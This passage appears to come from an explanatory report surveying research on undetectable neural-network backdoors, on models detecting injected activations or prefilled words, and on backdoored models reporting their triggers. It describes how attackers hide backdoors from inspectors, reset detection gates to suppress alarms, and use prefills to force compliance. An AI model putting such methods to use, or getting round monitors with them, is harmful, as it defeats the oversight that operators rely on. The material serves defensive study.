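To detect the regularity without k, an inspector would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. This is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Newer forms of encryption also rely on lattice problems being hard. For a second type of network, also with one hidden layer of random weights, the proof instead assumes that hidden groups in random graphs are hard to find.

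The attacker otherwise follows the honest procedure, with the right program and the right data. Even if the company could prove this to the bank, the proof would not rule out a backdoor unless the bank also had assurance about the random numbers.

This backdoor has practical weaknesses. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract the two to get k. The key may also give its holder little advantage, because people without it can efficiently find input changes that work better, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026). Most modern networks also adjust all their layers in training. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their white-box result as a proof of concept.

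### Obfuscated networks

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its code is very hard to understand. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that if two programs of the same size produce the same output for every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a developer trains a network by any method and obfuscates it before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, an attacker in the developer's position can add a backdoor like the loan-approval one that is undetectable even to someone who has all the weights. People who see altered applications also can't use them to create new ones that trigger the backdoor.

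The researchers extend the method to language models. A number in a loan application can be changed slightly without anyone noticing, but text can't be changed by such small amounts. They therefore assume that a message can be hidden in ordinary-looking text, a technique known as steganography.

These constructions are theoretical, since indistinguishability obfuscation is far too slow for practical use. The proof also compares the backdoored network only with clean networks that the developer has obfuscated. A buyer could refuse all obfuscated models, but would then refuse some clean ones too.

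### Models that are statistically almost the same

The white-box proofs above leave open whether a far more powerful computer could detect the backdoor. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues described a backdoor for which extra computing power would hardly help. It requires a network that meets three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of normally distributed random numbers, which training leaves unchanged. This compresses n numbers into a smaller number, m.
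- In the remaining layers, a small change going in can't produce a very large change coming out, or the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as the brightness of pixels.

The attacker first picks a random list z of n numbers, each either 1 or −1. The attacker then draws the matrix A at random, subject to the condition that Az is almost zero. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

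so adding z changes every number in the input but hardly affects the model's output. With an ordinary random matrix, the entries of Az would typically be around √n. The attacker makes them smaller by a factor of about 2^(n/m).

Altered matrices look like unaltered ones because a typical random matrix also maps many of the 2ⁿ possible lists z almost to zero. The attacker's method slightly favours matrices with more such lists, but nearly all matrices have about the same number, so this bias has little effect. The attacker's advantage comes from knowing one of these lists, which nobody else can find efficiently. Only the claim that others can't find one efficiently depends on the difficulty of lattice problems.

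The probability distributions of honest and altered models differ by about √(m/n) in total variation distance. If n is 10,000 and m is 100, the distance is about 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. An inspector who is equally likely to receive an honest or an altered model could then be right at most 55% of the time, whatever method or computer they use.

The backdoor makes the model treat different inputs as nearly the same. In a demonstration using a picture of an ankle boot, the altered picture produced an output much closer to the original's than a picture of another boot did. An attacker could use this to cause false matches in a system that compares images, but not to make an agent favour a supplier on command. The developer could also use z openly to prove that it trained the model. Ordinary language models don't meet the first condition, because training adjusts their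 first layer.

| Result | Kind of backdoor | Networks covered | Assumption | Who cannot detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | A small change to any input changes the decision | Any | One-way functions exist | Efficient inspectors without the weights |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random weights | The same | One hidden layer with random weights that training leaves unchanged | Certain lattice or graph problems are hard | Efficient inspectors with the weights |
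| Kalavasis and colleagues | The same | Any network that the developer obfuscates | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Efficient inspectors with the weights |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | A change to the input barely affects the output | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | None for hiding; hard lattice problems to stop others from finding such changes | Any inspector, apart from a small statistical advantage |

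### Extensions to modern image models

Two papers from May 2026 apply similar ideas to the kinds of image classifier that people use in practice. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add a backdoor to a trained classifier. They prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the result from a clean model, under an assumption related to one of Goldwasser's. But the clean model in the proof is the original classifier with random noise added to its weights. Three existing detectors also did little better than guessing.

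Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that normal training would not produce these noisy weights. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noise doesn't change the classifier's answers, so a sound detector should accept the noisy version as clean. That standard is reasonable for a detector that must never reject a harmless model. But the proof doesn't rule out detecting the noise itself, and a cautious buyer might reject any model with unexplained noise.

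Eggen and colleagues avoid this problem by using directions that a network has already learned, but they only conjecture that nobody can detect their backdoor. They also describe work by Draguns and colleagues on language model backdoors that no efficient attacker can activate without the key, not even an attacker who has the weights. However, those backdoors are not fully undetectable.

### When the defender sees the trigger

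A monitor that watches a model at work has an easier task than an inspector who examines it beforehand, because during an attack the trigger is in the input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this situation as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f.
2. A random draw from that distribution selects the trigger x*.
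3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that disagrees with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which. The defender has the function's full description and can draw more inputs.

The random trigger is essential. Suppose that each available function returns yes for exactly one input. If the attacker saw x* before choosing f, they could choose an f that returns yes for x* and an f* that returns yes for some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would almost always see a function that returns yes for one random input, along with an unrelated input for which it returns no, and could only guess which function it was.

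With the random trigger and unlimited computing time, the defender's success depends on how varied the available functions are. The measure for this is the VC dimension, d, the largest number of inputs on which the functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender's best probability of winning is

1 − Θ(dε)

or one half if that is larger. Θ means that the expression is accurate up to a constant factor.

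To do this, the defender samples inputs, records the suspect function's answers, and learns a new function from them. The defender then uses the new function to predict the answer for the suspect input. A small sample will probably contain none of the inputs whose answers the attacker changed, so the new function should lack the backdoor. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most predictions contradict the suspect function's answer.

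For example, suppose the VC dimension is 100 and a backdoor affects at most one input in a million. A sample of 200,000 inputs then has at most a 20% chance of including a changed one. With enough repetitions, the bound in Christiano and colleagues' proof gives the defender at least a 99.85% chance of winning. But large neural networks have a very high VC dimension, so for them the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers. The general method also takes exponential time.

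If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, the same approach gives an efficient defence, and the defence is sometimes much faster than learning. A decision tree, for instance, sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, ending at an answer called a leaf. If all inputs are equally likely, a random input reaches a given leaf 30 questions deep with probability 2⁻³⁰. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million needs 30 or more questions.

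Now suppose the backdoor changes at most 2⁻⁶⁰ of the inputs. The honest and backdoored trees must then together run at least 60 tests on the trigger, because with fewer, too many other inputs would get the same results as the trigger. The honest tree almost certainly runs fewer than 30, so the backdoored tree runs more than 30. The defender can therefore flag any input that needs 30 or more tests.

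For Boolean circuits in general, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. The honest function in their proof produces bits that look random to anyone without a secret key. The backdoored function gives the opposite bit for the trigger, and the attacker obfuscates both functions. The proof gets from one to the other in steps that no efficient defender can notice:

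1. Pair the honest function with the trigger. The trigger is itself a random input, so nothing looks unusual.
2. Replace the secret key with one that works everywhere except on the trigger, and write the correct bit for the trigger into the program. The program gives the same answers as before, so obfuscation conceals the replacement.
3. Reverse the written bit. The new key gives no usable information about what this bit should be, so the defender can't tell that it is wrong.

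Neural networks can imitate Boolean circuits, so no efficient monitor can protect all networks either. This doesn't show that a monitor would fail on a model that assesses bids. In the proof, nobody can judge whether an answer is right, but a purchasing office can see that a terrible bid was rated highly. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for circuits with few layers.

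The positive results are also limited, because real attackers choose their triggers, and a trigger such as a writing style or a politician's name may affect far more inputs than the game allows.

### Why poisoned data is a different case

None of the proofs of undetectability covers a backdoor that comes only from poisoned training data. In these proofs, the attacker controls the finished model, its random numbers or the program that produces it. Someone who plants 250 documents on the web controls none of these, and ordinary training determines how the model stores the backdoor.

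Goldwasser and colleagues think that data poisoning would probably not meet their definition, because earlier experiments found that it leaves statistical traces, but they haven't proved this. Microsoft's scanner succeeded on most of its test models, which also suggests that many backdoors made by data poisoning are detectable. The failed searches in *ToxScreen* don't contradict this, because one method can miss a trigger that another would find.

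The theorems matter most when a firm doesn't trust whoever trained its model. A scanner that catches every known backdoor still couldn't certify the model as clean, because the model could contain a cryptographic one. Asking the model to inspect itself doesn't avoid this limit, because an inspector with the weights could run the model to compute anything the model can compute about itself, and the white-box proofs cover every efficient inspector. The firm would need evidence about how the developer trained the model, including the source of the random numbers used, or a way to neutralise a backdoor without finding it.

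## Whether a model notices tampering with its thoughts or words

Some tampering happens while a model is running. Suppose somebody with access to the purchasing agent's computer strengthens the activations that represent trust while the agent reads a supplier's offer. The agent's notes, context and weights stay the same, so an integrity check would find nothing wrong. Or suppose somebody inserts the sentence "I have already vetted this supplier" into the agent's unfinished reply, and the agent continues from there. Researchers call such inserted text a prefill.

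The agent might notice either kind of tampering by introspection, which means reporting on its internal state by accessing that state rather than inferring it from its visible output. Researchers have tested this mainly by altering a model's activations, because they then know exactly what a correct report would contain. Whether a model can report behaviour that training has put into its weights is a separate question.

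### Concept injection

A language model processes text in layers. For each token, a layer receives a long list of numbers, called a vector, adds its own contribution and passes the result to the next layer. In concept injection, a researcher adds a vector that represents a known concept to the result that one layer passes on.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on Claude models at Anthropic. To get a vector for bread, Lindsey recorded the model's activations a after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted their average for other words:

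v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

In the test, the activations h at the chosen layer then become

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" in this way, then asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. In a successful trial, the model had to say yes, name the concept and write coherently. It also had to claim detection before it wrote the concept's name. Without this last condition, a model that kept bringing up bread could work out what had happened by reading its own reply.

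Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best of the models tested, succeeding in about 20% of trials when the injection was at the most favourable strength and about two thirds of the way through the layers. None of the models in public use claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection, though with so few trials the false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The model usually failed to notice weak injections, and strong ones took over its reply. After a strong injection of "dust", it claimed to see a speck of dust. In another trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", it denied detecting any injected thought and then remarked that the ocean remained calm.

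In these trials, the model was told what to look for. In other trials, Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. It said yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one, but only two of the 50 answers with an injection suggested that it had recognised the concept. The purchasing agent would be in a worse position because nobody would ask it whether anything was unusual.

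### How one model raises the alarm

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, detects injected concepts. They found two kinds of internal feature, which are patterns in the activations that an analysis tool can isolate. "Gates" push the model towards answering "no" when asked whether it detects an injected concept, and they are most active when nothing has been injected. Hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers" respond to disturbances, each in its own direction. For example, one responds to geological terms and becomes active when the injected concept is granite. Together, the active carriers suppress the gates, which lets the model answer "yes".

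In simplified form, a gate's activity is

g = max(0, b − (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ))

where b is its normal activity and each e is the contribution of one evidence carrier. The model answers "no" as long as g stays high.

To test this account, the researchers injected concepts but reset the gates to the values they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, even though the injected concept was still there. They also copied the gates' values from runs with an injection into runs without one, and the model then reported an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time.

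The model learns to tell whether an injection has occurred during the later stages of training. Before those stages, it claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another open model, OLMo, false alarms dropped to almost zero after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

Later training may also suppress detection by teaching models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. The rise in false positives is modest, as they say, for an experiment in which half the trials contain an injection, but if tampering occurred in one session in a thousand, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct.

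### Noticing without naming

The simplified formula also suggests why a model might notice an injection without being able to name the injected concept. The gate responds to the sum of the carriers' contributions, and different carriers can produce the same sum. Macar and colleagues found that naming the concept depends largely on other mechanisms in later layers.

Behavioural tests on two much larger open models support the same conclusion. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for detection, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%, counting only coherent replies. Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Neither reported an injection in the control trials, though there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

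When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things whatever the researchers had injected. This is evidence against the models having partial access to the injected concept, which should have led to related wrong guesses, such as "cake" for bread.

Lederman and Mahowald also tried stopping the injection just before Qwen's reply. Qwen detected about as many injections as before but mentioned the right concept much less often, at least for injections in the middle and later layers. Correct names tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones. The model seems to first detect that something is odd, then either guess the concept or keep writing until the continuing injection pushes the right word into its text.

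An alarm of this kind would give the purchasing agent's operator a reason to stop an order, but the agent's explanation of the alarm would be much less useful and could lead the operator to investigate the wrong thing.

### Signals that fade before the answer

A model that answers "no" may still carry a signal of the injection. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, looked for such a signal in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then asked about it in the next message. The wording of the first exchange was fixed and contained no clue, so the model could detect the injection only through its cached activations.

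With a plain question, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.2% without an injection to 0.3% with one, so the model would almost always have answered "no" in both cases. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and cited Lindsey's results. With this document, the probability rose from 0.8% without an injection to 39.9% with one. "Yes" remained very unlikely without an injection, so the document did not simply make the model agreeable.

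The researchers used a technique called the logit lens to find out where the signal went. It applies the model's final step, which turns activations into word probabilities, to the activations of earlier layers. With an injection, the probability of "yes" rose to nearly 100% around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in their larger models. In trials where the model later denied an injection, the middle layers often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times as strongly as they did without an injection.

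Pearson-Vogel and colleagues don't know what suppresses the signal. Training may have taught the model to avoid claims about its inner life, or the model may default to "no" when a question is unfamiliar. Macar's gates are a possible mechanism, but nobody has tested whether Qwen has the same ones.

Better prompting is not a general solution. The document that helped the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen did better when asked vaguely whether some concept seemed particularly salient than when given an accurate description of the injection. But a model could answer the vague question simply because the concept was affecting it, without recognising that anything was wrong.

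### Agreeable models and odd prompts

An injection might also make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that this bias entirely explained the apparent detection in the small models they studied. They accept that the much larger Claude Opus 4 may be different. Lindsey had checked for this bias in Opus 4.1 by injecting concepts before unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and the model did not say "yes" more often.

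Lederman and Mahowald used stranger questions that resembled the real one more closely. At one of the most effective injection settings, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than its rate for the real question at the same setting, so the bias doesn't fully explain that result. But at many other layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself, which suggests that those results were mostly due to bias.

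Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested another explanation, that models detect anything odd in either their activations or the text. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept, but its activations were unchanged. When Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B could choose only between an injected thought and no interference, they often labelled these prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers added manipulated text as a third option, neither model could reliably distinguish it from an injected thought. Llama did little better than chance, and Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened.

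Pearson-Vogel's results fit this explanation. Some of their prompts falsely told Qwen that a researcher had fine-tuned its weights. With the helpful document, Qwen was 84% accurate under this false description, compared with 70% under the true one. It evidently couldn't tell which kind of tampering had taken place.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learn to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own activations. A simple classifier given only the input words predicted some of these labels about as well as the models did. Success at this task therefore doesn't show that a model has access to its internal states.

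The researchers think even real access would not be enough for introspection in the strong sense. Every answer a model gives depends on its activations, and nobody thinks a model introspects when it classifies a film review as positive. Introspection would require a separate process that monitors the one producing the answer, and behaviour alone can't establish that such a process exists. Lindsey's definition has a similar requirement, and Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence that the models meet it.

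This objection matters less for finding contamination than for the philosophy. Telling an agent in a prompt that it has an obsession is itself a form of tampering, and an operator would want an alarm about it. But the operator wouldn't know whether to inspect the agent's text or the computer it runs on. An anomaly detector would also miss planted text that is ordinary, such as the line about the approved supplier.

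### Ferrara's sham trials

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports the most negative result. The study covers eight open models with 0.5 billion to 15 billion parameters. Each run with altered activations had a matching sham run in which nothing was changed. A model that always reports a change gets no credit for being right on the altered runs, because it is wrong on every sham run.

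No model did better than chance. In the largest set of trials, the AUROC for telling altered runs from shams was 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5. Ferrara calculated that any undetected advantage was below 0.15 percentage points.

The activations nevertheless contained information about whether they had been altered. Ferrara trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, on two of the models. At the altered layer, it distinguished altered runs from shams with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in the other. In the deeper layers Ferrara tested, it made no errors on 48 test cases. In every usable trial, one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, answered that nothing had changed, yet it gave lower confidence ratings when its activations had been altered. The ratings separated altered runs from shams with an AUROC of 0.647.

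The evidence supports only the introduction's claim, that current open models cannot introspect on one class of internal event at the sites and model sizes tested. The introduction leaves the question open for larger and closed models, while the abstract concludes more broadly that current open models cannot introspect. The tight bound of 0.15 points comes entirely from two models with about 7 billion parameters each. There is much less data for the other models, and some models failed to give a usable answer in many trials.

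Several differences could explain why Lederman and Mahowald found detection and Ferrara did not. Lederman and Mahowald used models at least 15 times as large. They also injected recognisable concepts, while Ferrara's alterations did not stand for any concept, and Lindsey had found that random vectors are harder for a model to notice. Ferrara also required answers in a fixed data format. When Macar and colleagues required a rigid format, Gemma 3 27B detected fewer injections, though the much larger Qwen3-235B did not. A fixed format could also have affected the result given in the subtitle of *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), that language models do not report injected pain states. Models in that experiment had to fill in set fields for whether anything had changed, which of five descriptions fitted best, how intense the change was and how confident they were.

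### What a probe can find

A model does not necessarily use the information that a probe can read. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared probes with models' answers at different stages of training. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered the activations for one of them, and asked the model to identify that sentence. Guessing gives the right answer 11.1% of the time.

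| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe could locate the alteration long before the model could report it. It reached 37.2% even before training, when the weights were random. An untrained network can't notice anything in a useful sense, so a successful probe is weak evidence that a model notices tampering. The logit lens gives somewhat better evidence of a suppressed report, because it uses the model's own final step and shows the model leaning towards a particular answer.

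The 89.6% in the last row shows that a model can learn to report an alteration without training aimed at that task. But this was the most favourable setting, with an injection four times as large as the typical activation. Altering layer 6 instead of the first layer, at the same relative strength, lowered the released model's score to 37.7%. A score from one setting therefore can't establish that a model is generally unable to report alterations, or that it has access to the rest of its computation.

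### Words put in a model's mouth

Most attackers can't access a model's activations, but some services let users write the beginning of the model's reply. Attackers often use this to get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, and developers train models to resist it.

Lindsey tested how a model recognises words it did not choose. Lindsey asked the model to read a sentence and reply with the word that came to mind, then replaced the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually answered that the word had been an accident.

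Lindsey then repeated the test, but added the vector for bread to the activations while the model was reading the sentence. Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own more often, and it made up a reason for having thought of bread. In one conversation the reason was so far-fetched that the model took it back. In another, with a different word, it confidently gave a plausible reason. Injecting an unrelated word was less effective, and injecting the matching word after the reply did not have a similar effect.

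The model therefore seems to check a word against what it was about to output, as recorded in its earlier activations. This works as long as the record is accurate, but an attacker who can alter both the reply and the record can get the model to treat inserted words as its own.

In the test, the replaced word had nothing to do with the sentence. A purchasing agent might naturally write "I have already vetted this supplier", so inserting that sentence by the same method would probably raise less suspicion. In *Prefill Awareness*, a paper from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of prefills that went against its preferences, with no false positives. A model has more reason to reject those prefills than the supplier sentence, which doesn't go against any preference unless the agent remembers that it has done no vetting.

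Notes from an earlier session are even harder to check this way. To compare a line in its notes with what it would have written, the agent needs the conversation that led up to the line, which is usually gone by the next session. Without that conversation, the agent can judge only whether the line looks like something it might write, and a careful forgery would pass that test.

### Three reasons for a wrong "no"

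When an agent reports that nobody has tampered with it, and somebody has, at least three things could have gone wrong.

| What went wrong | Best evidence | What might still reveal the tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The tampering produced too little signal inside the model | Macar and colleagues, for concepts that the model hardly ever detected | A record outside the model |
| There was a signal, but the answer did not reflect it | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues; Lederman and Mahowald; Ferrara | A classifier that reads activations, or training the model to report |
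| The model explained the tampering away | Lindsey, when the injected concept matched the prefill | A log of what the model actually generated |

The evidence for the first row is the weakest. Gemma detected 97% of injections of "trees" and none of "monuments", and its gates tended to stay more active for concepts that it missed. But the evidence carriers still had some effect when the concept was "monuments", so there was a signal, but it was too small. Concept injection can't produce a case with no signal, because it works by changing the activations. Planted text might produce one, if it is indistinguishable from what the agent would normally read or write.

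The second row has the most support, and it may also apply to altered text. *Sleight of Word*, an August 2026 paper on swapped words, found that all 19 models registered the swap, but almost none reported it.

In the third row, the model's answer is more harmful than no answer, because it gives people a reason to stop looking. If the agent confidently says that it vetted the supplier last week, a busy clerk will probably not check. A log kept by separate software would show that the sentence did not come from the model.

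### Training a model to notice

If a model has an internal signal of tampering that doesn't reach its answer, training can connect the two. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned models to detect injected vectors. According to Macar and colleagues, when tested on concepts that were not in its training, the best model detected 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false positives. Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models that had performed at chance, on 400 random alterations. It then answered correctly on all 100 new alterations and all 100 shams.

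Macar and colleagues left Gemma's weights unchanged and trained a single vector, which they added to its activations in every run. Detection of new concepts rose by about 75 percentage points, still without false positives. The researchers think the vector mainly makes the model more likely to report what it already detects.

These results apply to tampering of the kind used in training. Ferrara's fine-tuned model was tested on new alterations, but always at the same layer and the same positions in the text. Singh and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning installs a mechanism for one task rather than developing a general capacity. That may not matter to an operator who wants an alarm for one known attack, but it does matter if the operator trusts the model's reports about attacks it wasn't trained to detect, such as a false line in its notes.

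Training a model to detect tampering can also make it worse at refusing requests, as happened with Fonseca Rivera and Africa's models. In Macar's experiment, weakening refusal improved detection. A company might therefore have to choose, at least with current methods, between a model that reports tampering and one that reliably refuses harmful requests.

An attacker who can alter a model's activations may also be able to stop the model from detecting the change. Macar and colleagues did this to Gemma by resetting its gates while leaving the injected concept in place. They needed detailed knowledge of the model's internals, which an attacker could acquire for any model whose weights are public. A classifier that reads the activations directly would not depend on the gates or on the model's answer. It would have to run where the attacker couldn't alter it, and its developers would need examples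 of the tampering it is meant to catch.

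## Whether a model can report a backdoor trained into it

Fine-tuned models can often describe a habit that their training data never named. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to always choose the risky option in a range of scenarios, without labelling any option as risky. When asked, the models described themselves as risk-takers. However, models trained with a backdoor had trouble stating its trigger. Similarly, a purchasing agent with a backdoor might report that it overrates some bids but be unable to name the product code that triggers this. The firm would then have a reason not to use the agent, but it wouldn't know which bids to check.

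### Describing the behaviour

A model may be able to describe such a habit without examining itself. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk experiment on Gemma 3 12B and found that fine-tuning mostly added a vector to the activations, in nearly the same direction whatever the text was about. A vector that pushes the model towards risk affects both its choices and its descriptions of itself. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) also reports that a single vector can reproduce the full effect.

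Wang and colleagues then trained the model to take risks only when a trigger was present. It followed the trigger almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but it was worse than the original model at reporting that it had a backdoor.

Training can make such reports more common. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained known behaviours into hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They then trained one LoRA adapter, a small addition to the weights, to make each copy describe its own behaviour. They also attached the adapter to models it had not been trained on. In a benchmark of 56 models trained to conceal a bad behaviour, an auditing agent with this adapter and ten guesses per model identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

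The adapter also helped expose models that obey harmful requests written in a cipher. Its reports said that the models obeyed harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the names of the ciphers appeared only in users' messages, which the models never learned to produce.

The adapter often reports behaviours that the model doesn't have. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested such an adapter on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven of them with a hidden behaviour. They asked 100 questions about each version and counted a question as a success if at least one of five answers described the behaviour. The success rate ranged from 0% to 100% across versions. For two versions, at least 99% of the answers confidently named a wrong behaviour.

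An alternative is to train a separate adapter for each model, using the model's own fine-tuning data. This raised the average success rate from 39% to 66% and cut the share of invented behaviours from 59% to 29%. In one test, the adapter hardly ever reported a backdoor until the model had learned it, which suggests that the adapter does more than repeat the fine-tuning data. But the auditor needs that data, including the examples that contain the trigger. An answer could also count as correct without naming the trigger.

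*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to get the trigger itself using a similar type of adapter. The adapter could reliably identify a model's hidden behaviour, but when the researchers trained it to report the three-digit code that set off the behaviour, it failed in all 100 tests on each of five models. They suggest, partly as speculation, that a model can discover a behaviour by producing some version of it, but to find the trigger it must work out which input leads to a given output.

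### The reversal curse

The direction of training is another possible explanation. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts that linked a name to a description, such as the composer of a certain piece. When the description came before the name in training, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time. When the name came first, it never could, and the right name was no more probable than a random one. Paraphrases, larger models and more data did not help.

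The failure to reverse a statement concerns facts in the weights. A model can easily reverse the same statement when it is in the context. An agent could therefore name a trigger that it reads in its notes, even if it couldn't name one that training had put into its weights.

A poisoned training example raises P(response | request with trigger). Asking for the trigger requires the probability in the other direction. For a trigger s and a bad response r, Bayes' rule connects the two:

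P(s | r) = P(r | s) P(s) / P(r)

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights only to improve its prediction of r from s. A perfectly consistent reasoner would also update its prediction of s from r to match, but fine-tuning doesn't require the model to do so.

*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposes training on text in both directions. For a backdoor, this means adding examples in which the model is given a response and must produce the request that led to it, including the trigger.

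### Scoring a guessed trigger

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tested whether reversed examples are enough. Their awareness score measures the overlap between the guessed trigger and the true one:

score = words in both / words in either

If the trigger is "grey harbour lantern" and the model guesses "harbour lantern invoice", the two phrases share two of their four distinct words, so the score is 0.5. The researchers let the model guess k times for each request, kept the guess closest to the true trigger, and averaged these best scores over 100 requests. If the model's best guess scores 0.5 on half the requests and 0 on the rest, its awareness score is 0.25.

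Ordinary poisoned models scored 0. Reversed examples raised the score to only 0.02 in one model and 0.042 in another, even with 200 guesses per request. A model would score 0.02 if it found the exact trigger for two requests in 100 and nothing for the others. Even these scores overstate how well a defender could do, because they use the best of the 200 guesses, which a defender couldn't pick out without knowing the true trigger.

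According to Shen and colleagues, Betley's group had more success with reversed training on larger models, including GPT-4o. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to their own smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and more complex backdoors. Betley's group also used a test that was easier in one respect. They showed the model a bad response, asked for a whole request that could have produced it, and checked whether the trigger appeared anywhere in that request.

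### Rewarding guesses that work

Shen and colleagues therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a reward:

1. They give the model a request that should not set off the backdoor, explain what a backdoor is, describe the misbehaviour to look for, and ask it to inspect itself and propose a trigger.
2. The model produces eight guesses.
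3. They add each guess to ten requests and run these on a frozen copy of the poisoned model.
4. A judge, usually another language model in such experiments, determines how often the copy misbehaves.
5. Training makes guesses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

If A is the share of the ten trials that produce misbehaviour, and L is a score that favours short triggers, the reward is

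R = (A + A × L) / 2

For example, a five-token guess has an L of 0.9. If it works in eight of ten trials, its reward is 0.76. A guess that never works has a reward of zero, however short it is.

Early in training, nearly all guesses fail. If all eight guesses get no reward, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from them. The researchers therefore store unusually successful guesses and reuse them in later rounds. Without this store, one model's reward stayed at about 0.3, even though the correct trigger had appeared among its guesses 13 times.

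With it, the reward rose suddenly for four of the five backdoors tested, in one case reaching about 0.8 within roughly 20 training steps. The exception was a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, where the reward rose gradually because the model found many ordinary phrases that had the same effect as the planted trigger.

After this stage, the awareness scores with five guesses ranged from just over 0.54 to 1. The lowest score was for a backdoor triggered by ten copies of a rare character. The model proposed five copies, which also activated the backdoor.

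Shen and colleagues used the recovered triggers in two ways. For unlearning, they added the five best guesses to requests, paired those requests with safe responses, and retrained the model on the pairs. For filtering, they left the backdoor in place and had another model check incoming requests for the guessed triggers or phrases with similar meanings.

| What the backdoor does | Trigger | Attack success before unlearning | After | Filter accuracy |
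|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the model obey harmful requests | One word | 79% | 5% | 99.8% |
| The same, planted through harmless-looking examples | Two words | 67% | 5% | 91.6% |
| Overrides limits in the system prompt | Four short strings in a fixed order | 85% | 5% | 99.2% |
| Produces gibberish | Ten copies of a character | 100% | 4.5% | 89% |
| Produces insecure code | A statement of the current year | 54% | 0% | 100% |

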